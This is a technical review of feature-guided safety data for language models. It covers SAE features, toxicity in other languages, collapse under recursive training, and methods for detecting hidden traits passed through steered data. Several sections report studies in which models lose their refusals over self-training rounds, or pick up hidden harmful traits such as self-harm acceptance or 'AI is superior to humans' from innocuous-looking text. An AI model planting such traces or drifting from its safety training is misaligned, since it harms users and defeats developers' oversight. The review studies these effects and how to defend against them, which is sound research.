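A different model's features might detect harms that a model's own features miss. Li and colleagues tested this with LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. They tried all 27 combinations of which model supplied the features, which wrote the examples and which served as the toxicity classifier.

In this experiment, no model did best with data based on its own features. With Qwen2 as the classifier, data based on Llama's features gave an AUPRC 1.60 to 5.13 points higher than data based on Qwen2's own, depending on which model wrote the examples. Llama's features were also best for Mistral, and Mistral's were best for Llama. The gains for Qwen2 are probably not just training noise, since its score varied by only 0.88 points between runs in a related test, though the 1.60-point gain is less certain than the 5.13-point gain.

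It is less clear why Qwen2 was a weak guide. It activated the fewest features that the judge rated as explicitly toxic, while Mistral activated the most. Li and colleagues suggest that Qwen2's stronger safety training suppresses such features. If so, a well-trained chat model could be a poor guide for further safety training, because its list would be missing the harms it refuses best.

However, Qwen2 was also the best of the three at detecting toxicity before the new data was added, with an AUPRC of 51.44, against 38.97 for Llama and 27.66 for Mistral. It could evidently recognise many toxic queries for which its SAE offered few targets. This suggests that much of the loss came from the SAE or the labels rather than the model. A better SAE for Qwen2 might have closed the gap without using Llama.

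Li and colleagues interpret the exchange as evidence that model families share a feature space. They also cite one dataset, which Llama generated from its own features, that raised AUPRC by 10 points for Llama, 20 for Mistral and 17 for Qwen2. But only text passes between the models, and examples about buying heroin can help any classifier trained on too few of them, whether or not its internal direction for heroin resembles Llama's. The results show that a list of one model's gaps can be useful for another model, which matters more to a developer than whether their features match.

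Borrowing features from other models can add harms that one model's list lacks, but not harms that every list omits. Averaging scores from several models similarly improved the filtering of risky training data. All three lists depended on a judge that read short labels, so a misuse that looks like phone support could be missing from all of them.

### Toxicity in other languages

A feature may respond to a harm in one language and not in another. The Qwen Team tested this on toxic and clean texts in 13 languages, using Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. For each language, it set aside 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean examples and calculated, for every feature,

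Δ = share of toxic texts that activate it − share of clean texts that activate it.

If a feature fires on 1,400 of the toxic texts and 100 of the clean ones, Δ is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. The team kept up to ten features with the highest Δ and classified a new text as toxic if any of them fired on any token. This method avoids both the labels and the relevance judge.

On 500 toxic and 500 clean English texts, the best layer's F1 score was above 0.90 for both models. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and calling every text toxic would score 0.67 here.) When the team applied the features it had found in English to the other languages, they worked well in Russian, French and several other European languages, substantially worse in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. The team plots these scores without stating the values. The features transferred better and more consistently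 in the larger model.

The team also found different features when it searched each language separately. The ten best features overlapped most between European languages, and more in the middle layers than in the first or last ones. This helps to explain the results in Chinese. Alibaba presumably trained Qwen3 on a great deal of Chinese text, so the model probably represents Chinese insults, but partly with different features from the ones it uses for English insults. The model may have learned less about Amharic. Combining features from several layers tended to help most in the harder languages, which suggests that the model had some of the relevant information but didn't represent it clearly in any single layer.

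Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, suggest that one possible cause is overlap between features for harm and features for the language itself. They translated questions about risky uses of technology from English into seven other languages and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. At every layer, they picked the five SAE features that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best identified the language of the question. To measure how closely the two groups' directions aligned, they took each harm feature's highest cosine with any of the five language features and averaged the results. Unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions have a cosine near 0.

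In the last third of the layers, where the harm features were most informative, the alignment averaged 0.30 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen2.5, reaching 0.57 for Hindi in Qwen2.5. In Gemma, the values were about 0.08 to 0.13. An experiment on Hindi questions suggests that the alignment has practical effects. Removing the five harm features while the models wrote their answers made all three give fewer harmful answers, but Llama and Qwen2.5 also shifted away from Hindi, while Gemma mostly kept to it.

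English was the outlier among the languages in all three models. In the late layers of Qwen2.5, the similarity between English safety features and those of any other language was at most 0.25, compared with 0.68 between the harm features for Arabic and Russian. If Qwen3 is organised the same way, English is a poor language for finding features that should work in every language.

This explanation is incomplete. Upadhyaya and Sikdar studied different models than *Qwen-Scope* did, didn't include Amharic, and looked for features that predict harmful answers, not toxic text. English features also transferred well to Russian in Qwen3, which is unexpected given how isolated English was in Qwen2.5. Gallifant and colleagues likewise found that a classifier using SAE features could detect toxicity in languages it wasn't trained on. The amount of training text in each language, or the similarity between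 two languages, could account for part of the pattern.

Uneven transfer between languages makes a coverage score harder to interpret. One English example is enough to mark a feature as covered, so the list of gaps won't include the same request in Amharic. If a developer writes an Amharic version anyway, it may not activate the feature, and the check on new examples would then discard it. A dataset with almost no harmful requests in Amharic could therefore get the same full coverage score as one that included them.

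### Harms the model already represents

The Qwen Team aims to link refusals to concepts the model already has, so a concept the model lacks is outside the method's scope. The team doesn't claim that its features cover every possible harm.

*Position* (2025) gives another reason to use SAEs despite their poor record against simple probes. It reviews the published results and argues that the failures mostly involve acting on concepts researchers had already chosen. SAEs have done better at discovering concepts nobody had specified, such as what makes people engage with a news headline. To build a probe for covert tracking, someone has to think of covert tracking and collect examples of it. An SAE might produce the feature without either step, and a developer could then notice that the safety data never activate it.

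Using a model's features is a good answer to the worry that hand-written categories leave out unusual harms, but there is still little evidence that features find harms people would overlook. The relevant toxicity features that Li and colleagues show concern robbery, hard drugs and cheating in exams, which a person listing bad requests could easily have included. A stronger test would give people the same budget to write categories by hand, then count the harms each list misses.

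The answer works less well for harms that the model doesn't represent. A model's ignorance sometimes limits the danger, since a model that has learned nothing about a poison can't help much in making it. But the husband needs only competent phone support, which the model can provide even if it doesn't represent his wife's lack of consent.

When the distinction between covert tracking and agreed sharing is lost in the SAE, the label, the relevance judge or the anchor set, the model itself still makes that distinction, but the developer gets no example that connects it to a refusal. The Qwen Team's method is meant to catch this kind of gap, so its limited aim doesn't excuse missing it.

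Within the method, listing unfamiliar subjects is what *Position* calls discovery, while checking whether a new text belongs to a listed subject is acting on a known concept, a task at which simple baselines have often outperformed SAEs. Both teams use the SAE for both tasks. Once a feature has led a developer to covert tracking, the developer could instead collect a few dozen examples and train an ordinary probe to check the remaining texts, including those about location apps or in Amharic that never activate the original feature.

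## What happens when the trained model guides the next round of data?

A developer who has filled the gaps in a safety dataset and trained a model on the result can use that model to look for more gaps. This creates a loop in which the model's features determine which examples the developer adds, and training on those examples changes the features used to choose the next ones. Harms that the features missed in the first round get no new examples, so they have less influence on the model used in the second round.

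The loop's behaviour depends on what the developer keeps fixed. If the original model and its SAE guide every round, coverage figures stay comparable because they are measured against the same list of features. But the blind spots also stay the same, and the developer soon runs out of features to target. The Qwen Team's data covered 99.74 per cent of the target features after one round, which would leave almost none for a second.

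The developer can instead recompute the features each round to look for new targets. This means running the texts through the newly trained model and applying either the old SAE or a new one.

### Three rounds with a blind spot

Suppose 300 of a dataset's 1,000 examples concern kinds of harm that no feature represents. In each round, the developer writes new examples only for kinds that the features do represent. The developer could add 1,000 of these to the dataset or use 500 to replace a random half of it.

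| Round | Adding: unrepresented kinds | Share | Replacing: unrepresented kinds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 300 of 1,000 | 30% | 300 of 1,000 | 30% |
| 1 | 300 of 2,000 | 15% | 150 of 1,000 | 15% |
| 2 | 300 of 3,000 | 10% | 75 of 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 300 of 4,000 | 7.5% | about 38 of 1,000 | 3.8% |

Adding examples makes the 300 a smaller share of the data but removes none of them. Replacing examples gives each of the 300 a one-in-eight chance of surviving three rounds, so about 38 remain and some kinds of harm disappear. If the 300 cover 30 kinds, with ten examples each, a kind loses all ten with a probability of about (7/8)¹⁰, or 26 per cent. About eight of the 30 kinds would then disappear, and the coverage score would not reflect any of these losses.

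Filtering can do more damage than replacement. If the developer keeps only examples that activate a safety feature, the first round could remove all 300. Recomputing the features could stop the decline if the retrained model or a new SAE represents some of the missing kinds, but this seems more likely while the data still contain examples of those kinds.

### The only second round so far

No published experiment seems to repeat feature-guided synthesis of refusal data over several rounds. The closest is Li and colleagues' two-round test of toxicity detection. After the first round, their classifier had an AUPRC of 61.08 per cent. They then used the trained classifier to look for features still missing and found 113. The new examples they wrote activated 72 of these (63.72 per cent). Further training on those examples raised AUPRC to 64.18 ± 0.43 per cent.

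The second-round model had more data and more training, and Li and colleagues report no comparison with a model that got the same amount of extra training on untargeted examples. The 3.1-point gain is also smaller than the standard deviation of 4.41 points between runs in their main toxicity experiment. The result is consistent with a useful second round, but it is weak evidence that the new targets caused the improvement.

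In the main experiment, the first round left 39 of 214 features uncovered, but the trained classifier yielded a list of 113 missing features. If the data and the threshold were the same, at least 74 of the 113 were not among those 39, which would mean that training changed which features the texts activate.

### Models trained on their own output

Research on generative models covers many more rounds, though not with safety data. It began with a pessimistic result that Ilia Shumailov's team published in 2024. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates that result for a simple case. A researcher fits a normal distribution to n numbers, draws n new numbers from it, discards the old ones and repeats the process with the new ones. By chance, each sample is a little too narrow or too wide, and these errors multiply from round to round. A single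 round may widen the distribution, but its variance eventually shrinks to zero. This loss of variety is one common meaning of "model collapse".

Later work found that the outcome changes if the researcher keeps the old data. When every round adds n numbers to the pool, the expected variance settles at a fixed fraction of the original,

sin(π/√n) / (π/√n),

which is 98.4 per cent for n = 100. The protection has conditions, however. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity assumptions, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that it merely delays collapse.

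Selection can remove the protection. Qiao and colleagues analyse a loop that selects only the generated examples closest to a target, such as the centre of a small reference set, and adds them to the pool of all data collected so far. They prove that the mean moves to the target and the variance falls to zero, at least as fast as a constant times t^(−ψ), where t is the number of rounds and ψ is a positive constant. The loop keeps the original data, but their share of the pool shrinks with each round, as the share of the 300 examples does when the developer keeps adding others.

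They also tested selection on image generators over ten rounds. In each round they generated four times as many images as they needed, added a quarter of them to the pool, and trained on a random sample from the pool. The reference images came from parties that each held an uneven mix of classes. The table shows recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images the generated ones reproduce.

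| Images kept | CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | STL-10 (objects and animals) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random quarter | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Closest to the centre of a skewed reference set | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Chosen using references from ten parties | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The skewed reference reduced variety on CIFAR-10 but not on the other two collections. Qiao and colleagues suggest that faces resemble one another enough for even a skewed reference to help. Combining the references gave the best recall on all three collections. The pool held only generated images, so the experiment doesn't show how much keeping the original photographs would have helped.

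*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves that selecting by several reward functions can, under certain conditions, lead to a stable distribution that remains diverse, whereas selecting by one fixed reward tends to narrow the distribution. This theoretical finding is consistent with the result for combined references.

### A checker with outside knowledge

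Selection can also improve a model if the checker has information that the model lacks. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. Each time, a separate classifier kept the 10 per cent of images that looked most real. The best generator reached an FID of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for one trained on all 60,000 real images. FID measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. Without the classifier, quality fell severely.

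The pattern was similar for text. In each of 15 rounds, a small language model wrote news summaries and was then trained on the 12.5 per cent closest to human-written ones. Its scores rose, then levelled off. Without this selection, the scores fluctuated around their starting point.

Yi and colleagues explain the levelling off with a theorem about linear regression. With enough data in each round, the model's estimate converges to the checker's, even if the checker is wrong. Suppose the correct value is 10, the checker's estimate is 9, and each round halves the distance between the model and the checker. A model that starts at 13 moves to 11, 10, 9.5 and 9.25. Its error falls from 3 to zero in two rounds, so a developer who stopped there would conclude that the loop worked perfectly, but with further rounds the error rises towards 1.

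The checker's quality mattered in their experiments too. The best checker had trained on 60,000 real digits, 120 times as many as the generator started with. Checkers trained on fewer digits produced smaller gains, and the weakest led to an early plateau or a decline.

### Which of these results apply to internal features?

The difference between adding new examples to old ones and replacing the old ones applies directly here, since it depends only on how many old examples remain. A fixed anchor set also has the same limitation as a small reference set, because a harm missing from it never becomes a target.

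The theorem about selecting towards a single target applies less well to feature-guided synthesis, which generates examples for every missing feature and so spreads the data across the harms that the features represent. Any narrowing should show up in the harms that have no feature. It should also show up in the wording used for each feature, because Li and colleagues keep the candidates that activate that feature most strongly. This narrower wording would add to the loss of variety that steering can cause within a single round.

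The loop also doesn't have to be fully recursive. In the image experiments, each model learned from its predecessor's output, so every flaw could pass to the next round. Repeating the Qwen Team's procedure, in which other models do most of the writing, would pass on Qwen3-8B's choice of subjects but not its writing errors. If the safety data left out a harm, the student would probably still know about it but not refuse to help with it.

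Nothing here is fully equivalent to Yi and colleagues' checker. A model's own features add no new knowledge of which requests are harmful. The human conversations in the anchor set and the language model that judges the features do add some outside knowledge, but it can be applied only to features that the SAE supplies. A developer who recomputes the features every round therefore can't count on the steady supply of outside knowledge that improved the digits. Adding newly collected human requests to the anchor set each round would come closer to providing this.

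*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a related loop for general instructions. The loop diagnoses weaknesses in the current model, writes examples that target them, and keeps those near the edge of what the model knows. This resembles looking for missing features, but it doesn't test refusals.

### Refusals can weaken from round to round

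A model that repeatedly trains on its own output, a process called self-evolution, can come to refuse fewer harmful requests. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) tracked chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families through 500 steps of self-evolution. Their refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96 to 99 per cent to about 70 to 75 per cent, and most of the drop came in the first 200 steps.

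The form of training seems to affect how safely a model behaves. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examined Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself problems and uses reinforcement learning to learn from solving them. The resulting model behaved safely in 63.5 per cent of tests, compared with 52.25 per cent for a model fine-tuned to imitate the same kind of self-generated problems and solutions. The Qwen Team also trained its student by imitation, although on other models' text.

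These methods aim to improve ability, and adding refusals every round may not be enough to preserve the model's safety training. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a model can lose its safety training over repeated rounds even when it begins by refusing everything and the simulated users' messages encourage refusal. A developer who measures only feature coverage would not notice the decline.

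### Does an old SAE still work on the new model?

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, tested this over five rounds with two small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. In each round, one copy of each model trained on about 5.1 million tokens written by its predecessor, and a control copy trained on the same amount of real text. After five rounds, the perplexity of the copy trained on synthetic text (a measure of how poorly it predicts real text) was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

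The original SAE reconstructed the changed models' activations less and less accurately. In Gemma, the early layer barely changed, the middle layer changed moderately and the late layer changed most. This matters for the Qwen Team's approach, which takes features from a late layer (30 of 36). However, this experiment trained the models only on synthetic text and lowered their general quality, so a round of safety fine-tuning may cause much less drift.

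Gupte and colleagues then continued training the SAE on each new model's activations. Reconstruction largely recovered, but in Pythia the individual features remained less informative. They tested this by training simple classifiers to identify subjects such as professions, news topics and programming languages. Classifiers that used all the features did about as well as on the control model, but those that used only the best one, two or five did worse, so the information was still there but spread across more features. Gemma showed no consistent loss of this kind after the SAE's further training. Each sequence of models used one training seed, so some of the difference between Pythia and Gemma could be due to chance.

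Reconstruction can recover while the features change meaning. In a simplified example, suppose the SAE's first feature has the direction (1, 0), for covert tracking, and its second has (0, 1), for phone support. A text with the activation (3, 0) activates only the first feature. Now suppose adaptation changes the directions to (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The same text activates both features at about 2.1, and adding their contributions still gives (3, 0), so reconstruction is perfect. But the first feature now responds equally to covert tracking and phone support. If the developer keeps the old label, an ordinary question about a phone will count as coverage of covert tracking.

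Good reconstruction is therefore not enough to justify reusing old labels. More generally, training a model against an internal measure can make that measure less reliable.

### Do steering directions stay put?

Directions for character traits seem more durable. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for four traits from copies of OLMo-3-7B saved at 17 points in its pretraining. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. Adding these early vectors to the finished chat model still pushed its answers towards the trait, although vectors from later in pretraining generally worked better. The directions had persisted through the rest of pretraining and three stages of later training, including training on preference pairs.

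The vectors had changed during pretraining, however. The earliest usable ones had a cosine of about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. That is well above chance, since random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. But only 9 per cent of an early vector's squared length lies along the final direction. That overlap can be enough to push a model towards a trait but too little to measure the trait accurately, so a developer who screens data by projecting it onto an old vector could be measuring mostly something else.

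How well the vectors lasted also varied by trait and model. On Apertus-8B, a second model, vectors for "evil" from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the chat version, while those for sycophancy and impoliteness mostly still worked. In OLMo-3, the directions moved most early in pretraining, which suggests that a short round of fine-tuning would shift them less. The study didn't test refusal directions or repeated rounds of synthetic data.

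Refusal may be less stable. *SafeEvo* (2026) tracked the refusal circuit of Llama-3-8B, the parts of the model that produce refusals, through the early stages of safety training and found that the circuit's composition changed gradually. This is a reason to recheck refusal directions after each round, though it doesn't contradict the persona findings, since different parts of a model can write to the same direction.

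### Recomputing a direction from the previous round's data

A developer who recomputes a steering vector must choose which examples to average, and the previous round's training data are the obvious source. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own fine-tuning data make better vectors. They used Tülu-3-8B, whose training data are public, and computed refusal vectors from seven datasets, with 128 refusals and 128 helpful answers from each. They scored each vector by the share of prompts on which some steering strength could reverse the model's behaviour, making it answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one.

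Vectors from the three datasets used to train Tülu scored 0.924 to 0.990, while those from the other four scored 0.730 to 0.977. These results fit the idea that a model's refusal direction reflects what its safety data covered. If so, a direction recomputed after every round would carry forward the gaps in the earlier rounds' data.

Results from the control model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, weaken that reading. Llama is not known to have trained on any of the seven datasets, but the three that Tülu trained on gave stronger vectors on Llama too. Their average lead was 0.090 on Llama, compared with about 0.066 on Tülu. Without Do-Not-Answer, a weak dataset from outside Tülu's training data, the lead on Tülu shrinks to about 0.012. In the closest comparison, between two parts of the CoCoNot collection, the part that Tülu trained on scored 0.924 and the part left out of its training scored 0.928.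 The three datasets may simply contain clearer examples of refusal and compliance.

The experiment does show that the choice of examples matters, since scores on Llama alone ranged from 0.667 to 0.960 depending on the dataset. A recomputed vector can also inherit gaps in the previous round's data without any special link to the model's training, because it is an average over the chosen examples. If those data contain no requests about covert tracking, no activations from such requests enter the average.

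## How can hidden artifacts be found and reduced?

A developer can look for artifacts in the data before training or in the trained model's behaviour. Testing the data takes fewer resources and can stop a bad dataset before a model learns from it. But reading the text is a poor way to find the traces that steering leaves in word choices. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried a keyword search and GPT-4o on four datasets that looked harmless but changed a model's preferences. Neither method flagged any of them, which is unsurprising because the team had already removed suspicious texts with the same kinds of filter. Running the data through the model that the developer intends to train is a more promising test.

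### Recovering the steering vector from the data

If a student can learn a steering vector from text, a developer can try to extract that vector without training a student. Morgulis and Hewitt freeze the original model and add one trainable vector v to its activations at a range of neighbouring layers:

h ← h + αv/‖v‖.

They adjust the vector v, the strength α and the range of layers to maximize the probability of the dataset's texts. Then they compute the cosine between the resulting v and the vector that steered the teacher. The table shows some of the scores for lists of numbers, averaged over four random seeds.

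| What the teacher's vector promoted | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| An animal (average of nine) | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| "AI is superior to humans" | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm as an acceptable way to cope | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| "You should rob a store" | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Everything is hopeless | 0.48 | 0.16 |

The averages for animals were 0.68 on Phi-3-mini and 0.52 on Llama-3.2-3B. Lists from an unsteered teacher gave scores near zero. Recovery can therefore reveal a harmful direction that would rarely show up in a student's answers, though it nearly failed for hopelessness on Qwen.

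A developer who didn't do the steering has no original vector to compare with, so Morgulis and Hewitt also have the model describe the vector they recovered. They add it at strengths from 0 to 10 while the model answers short neutral questions such as "Who are you?" GPT-4o then reads all the answers and guesses what the vector represents. On DeepSeek, a second judge gave nearly all the guesses about animals the top score of 3, and those about whole statements between 1.5 and 3. The model's answers can be close but inexact, as when Qwen, given the vector for "I hate immigrants", wrote that it hated Chinese people.

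The method doesn't require knowing the trait, but it assumes that the teacher was steered by one fixed vector across neighbouring layers. It failed in preliminary tests on data from instructed teachers. Safety data pose another difficulty. Steered refusals differ from the model's ordinary text in subject and tone as well as in any hidden trace, so a vector trained on them would probably represent all of these differences. Subtracting a second vector, trained on an unsteered model's answers to the same requests, might isolate the part due to steering.

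### Comparing gradients with suspected directions

Hadley and Gultepe tried a quicker test that requires no training. They ran each dataset through the original model and computed the average gradient of its prediction loss with respect to the activations at one layer. This gradient shows how the activations would need to change to improve the model's predictions on that dataset. They then compared the gradient with the steering vectors for several animals.

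In Gemma 2B, each steered dataset's gradient matched its own animal's vector better than the other animals' vectors. The match was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. Average activations, which are simpler to compute, showed no match. On data from instructed teachers, neither gradients nor activations revealed the animal in either model. Blank and colleagues found a weak signal in such data, but they used a different comparison, between biased and neutral numbers.

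The test needs a list of suspected directions. Hadley and Gultepe say they probably couldn't have identified the animals without the correct vectors, and that a developer would not usually have such a list. A developer who steered the data has at least the vector they used, and can add known directions for refusal, sycophancy and other traits. This list would help check for expected side effects, but not for a trait nobody has thought of.

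### Predicting behaviour before training

Wang and colleagues try to predict what a model will do after training. They average the last-token activations across the training texts, multiply the average by a strength α, and add it to the untrained model's activations while it answers test questions. If the answers change, they predict that training on the data would change them in the same way. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B. The first four rows give the share of answers that named the target, and the other rows give the share that were unsafe.

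| Training data | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden preference for pandas | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| Hidden preference for Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| Hidden preference for the UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Hidden preference for New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |
| Everyday instructions, some about safety | 40.8 | 41.9 | 47.3 |
| Everyday instructions, none about safety | 40.8 | 44.9 | 52.1 |
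| Secure code | 40.8 | 47.9 | 45.1 |
| Insecure code | 40.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

The method predicted the right direction of change for every preference except New York, one of the four tested, though it greatly underestimated the change for Reagan. It also correctly predicted that all four of the other datasets would make the model less safe, but it ranked them badly. Secure code did the most damage, while the method predicted much more damage from both sets of everyday instructions.

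Even the correct predictions are open to doubt. For the instructions that included safety topics, subtracting the average raised unsafe answers to 48.0 per cent, slightly more than adding it did, so the increase may have little to do with the direction in which the data shift the model. Wang and colleagues also tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. If "best" means closest to the outcome after training, a developer couldn't choose the strength before training.

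The test takes about a fifth as much computing time as training. It doesn't require a candidate vector, but the developer must know which questions to ask. The datasets of hidden preferences follow earlier experiments that mostly used instructed teachers, so the method probably has some success on the kind of data where the other two tests failed.

### Finding a trait without knowing what to look for

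Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for an unknown trait by comparing several datasets from the same teacher. They fine-tune a separate copy of the original model on each one and record how its weights change. Skills should vary between the datasets, since code and conversation exercise different abilities, whereas a hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way every time. Their estimate of the trait's direction is

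û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄,

where Δ̄ is the average weight change and S is the matrix of variances and covariances between datasets. Applying S⁻¹ shrinks the directions on which the datasets disagree.

Suppose weight changes have two components, one for the trait and one for a skill. Three datasets give (1.1, 2), (0.8, 4) and (1.1, 6). The average is (1, 4), which points mostly towards the skill. The variances are 0.02 and about 2.67, with no covariance. Dividing each component's average by its variance gives (50, 1.5), which points almost entirely towards the trait.

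Egan and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, using seven tasks and teachers instructed to prefer an animal. They report that the method found the preferences without labels, and that removing the direction suppressed them with almost no effect on the tasks. Exaggerating the direction made the model mention the animal in answers about other subjects, which shows the developer what the trait is.

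The method always returns some direction, even if there is no hidden trait. It could easily return the wrong one for safety data. If every dataset teaches refusal, refusal is the most consistent change, and removing it would undo the training. A developer would do better to have the steered model write several unrelated kinds of text, such as code, summaries and recipes, and look for what the texts have in common.

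### A comparison with five arms

Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Developers therefore need to test the trained model as well as the data, and compare the model with others trained on data made in other ways.

No published experiment seems to separate the main artifacts of feature-guided safety data. The design below would separate them by changing one thing at a time. Every arm has the same number of examples, the same balance of harmful and harmless requests, and texts of similar length. In arms 2 to 4, a copy of the student's original model writes the data.

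| Arm | Training data | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written by people | – | – |
| 2 | Written by a model without a list of features | Arm 1 | Stock phrases and other habits of model-written text |
| 3 | Written by the same model for missing features | Arm 2 | The benefit of targeting, and its blind spots |
| 4 | Same topics as arm 3, but with a random steering vector added during writing | Arm 3 | Damage, lost variety and traces caused by steering |
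| 5 | Arm 4's data, with a student from another model family | Arm 4 | Traces that only a related model can learn |

People who have seen neither the SAE's features nor the training data should choose which kinds of unsafe request to test. For each kind, they would write harmful requests to measure attack success and similar harmless ones to measure over-refusal. For covert tracking, a harmful request could come from a husband who wants to track his wife's phone, and a harmless one from a woman who has found a tracker in her car. Some harmful requests should be blunt and others understated, because a student trained on a narrow range of wording may refuse only the blunt ones.

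After the test, the researchers can check which of the chosen kinds have a feature in the SAE. Suppose arm 2 has an attack success rate of 30 per cent on every kind, while arm 3 has 15 per cent on kinds with a feature and 30 per cent on the rest. Targeting would then have helped only where the SAE could detect a gap, which an average over all kinds would not show.

The fifth arm needs an extra training run on arm 3's data, because a model from another family may be more or less safe to begin with. The researchers can then compare the change in each model. If random steering raises attack success from 20 to 30 per cent in the original student but from 25 to 28 per cent in the other model, the rises differ by 7 points. That difference could come from traces that depend on shared weights, but the second family may also be less sensitive to damaged text. Repeating the comparison with several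 families would make a difference in sensitivity a less likely explanation.

Arm 4 tests the effect of steering in general, because students learn random steering vectors too. A developer who plans to steer towards warmth, for example, should add a version that uses the warmth vector, scaled to the same length. Any change beyond that seen in arm 4 would come from what the warmth vector represents.

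The 200 harmful prompts probably used in *Qwen-Scope* would be too few to reliably detect a rise in attack success from 20 to 25 per cent. Detecting that rise with 80 per cent probability takes about 1,100 prompts if the two sets of results are independent, and fewer if researchers compare the same prompts in both arms. Each arm also needs several training runs, with tests at several points during training. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that a student's preference could rise sharply and then disappear before training ended. Preferences also drifted in students trained on neutral data, especially for animals the model already named often, so a change in one student means little without a control.

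### Remedies that researchers have tested

Hidden traces rarely pass between model families, so the simplest remedy is to use a teacher model from a different family than the student. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that recent work found transfer between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects, as safety prompts usually do.

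In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, for example, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) told Qwen3-30B to love an animal and had it answer everyday instructions and olympiad mathematics problems. They removed the answers that a keyword filter or a judge model linked to the animal, then trained a student model, Llama-3.3-70B, on the rest. The table shows how often the student then named the animal as its favourite, averaged over three animals, and how well it did the mathematics.

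| Change to the data or training | Named the animal (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 77 |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 22 | 78 |
| Paraphrase the answers in sections | 11 | 73 |
| Paraphrase each answer as a whole | 5 | 53 |
| Use 1,000 examples 16 times instead of 16,000 once | 2 | About the same |

Changing the model family didn't prevent transfer here. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that an animal preference transfers more easily than a complex trait, and that the student may partly have learned to favour a word. Safety traits may therefore not transfer the same way.

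The student itself did the paraphrasing, without any instruction about animals. Rewriting the answers removed more of the preference than rewriting the prompts, but it also removed some of the mathematics, partly because the student shortened long solutions. Refusals are shorter and contain less reasoning, so paraphrasing them might lose less useful content. Other studies disagree about paraphrasing prompts. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues report in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that it mostly suppresses transfer, but Yanagisawa and colleagues still found transfer in many of their tests with mathematics solutions.

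The choice of paraphrasing model also matters, because the model can pass its own preferences to the student. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. They kept only paraphrases that a judge rated as faithful and trained a copy of the model on 10,000 of them. Compared with a student trained on neutral paraphrases, this student named the loved animal more often, by 19 percentage points for dolphins and 11 for eagles. The effects for elephants and wolves were only 2 to 3 points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant. The preferences still rose by 18 points for dolphins and 13 for eagles when the original sentences insulted those animals.

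This experiment shows that a biased paraphraser can add a trace to text that had none, so developers should not use a steered model to reword clean safety data, even if every paraphrase is accurate. The experiment doesn't test whether a neutral paraphraser can remove a trace.

Training repeatedly on fewer examples worked best in Prasanna and colleagues' tests, perhaps because the student memorised particular wordings instead of learning the pattern behind them. They are unsure whether this would work for more complex traits. It would also conflict with the need for safety data to cover many kinds of harm in varied language. Inoculation prompting instructs the student to show the unwanted trait during training, then removes the instruction afterwards, so that the student associates the trait with the instruction. This also preserved the mathematics, but it worked well only when the instruction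 named the trait precisely. Developers can name the trait they steered towards, but they probably can't name the vector's side effects.

Yanagisawa and colleagues changed the training instead. They added a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions:

loss = ordinary training loss + λ(t) × KL(original model ‖ student).

The penalty's weight λ(t) stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero. With mathematics solutions from biased teachers, this cut the average rise in the preference from 3.3 to 0.9 points, while accuracy rose by 22.2 points instead of 23.0. Applying the penalty late in training worked less well. The team also tried to test misalignment, but couldn't reliably transfer it. The penalty might work less well for safety training than for mathematics, because safety training is meant to change how the model answers harmful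 requests, and the penalty resists that change.

### Cleaning the steering vector

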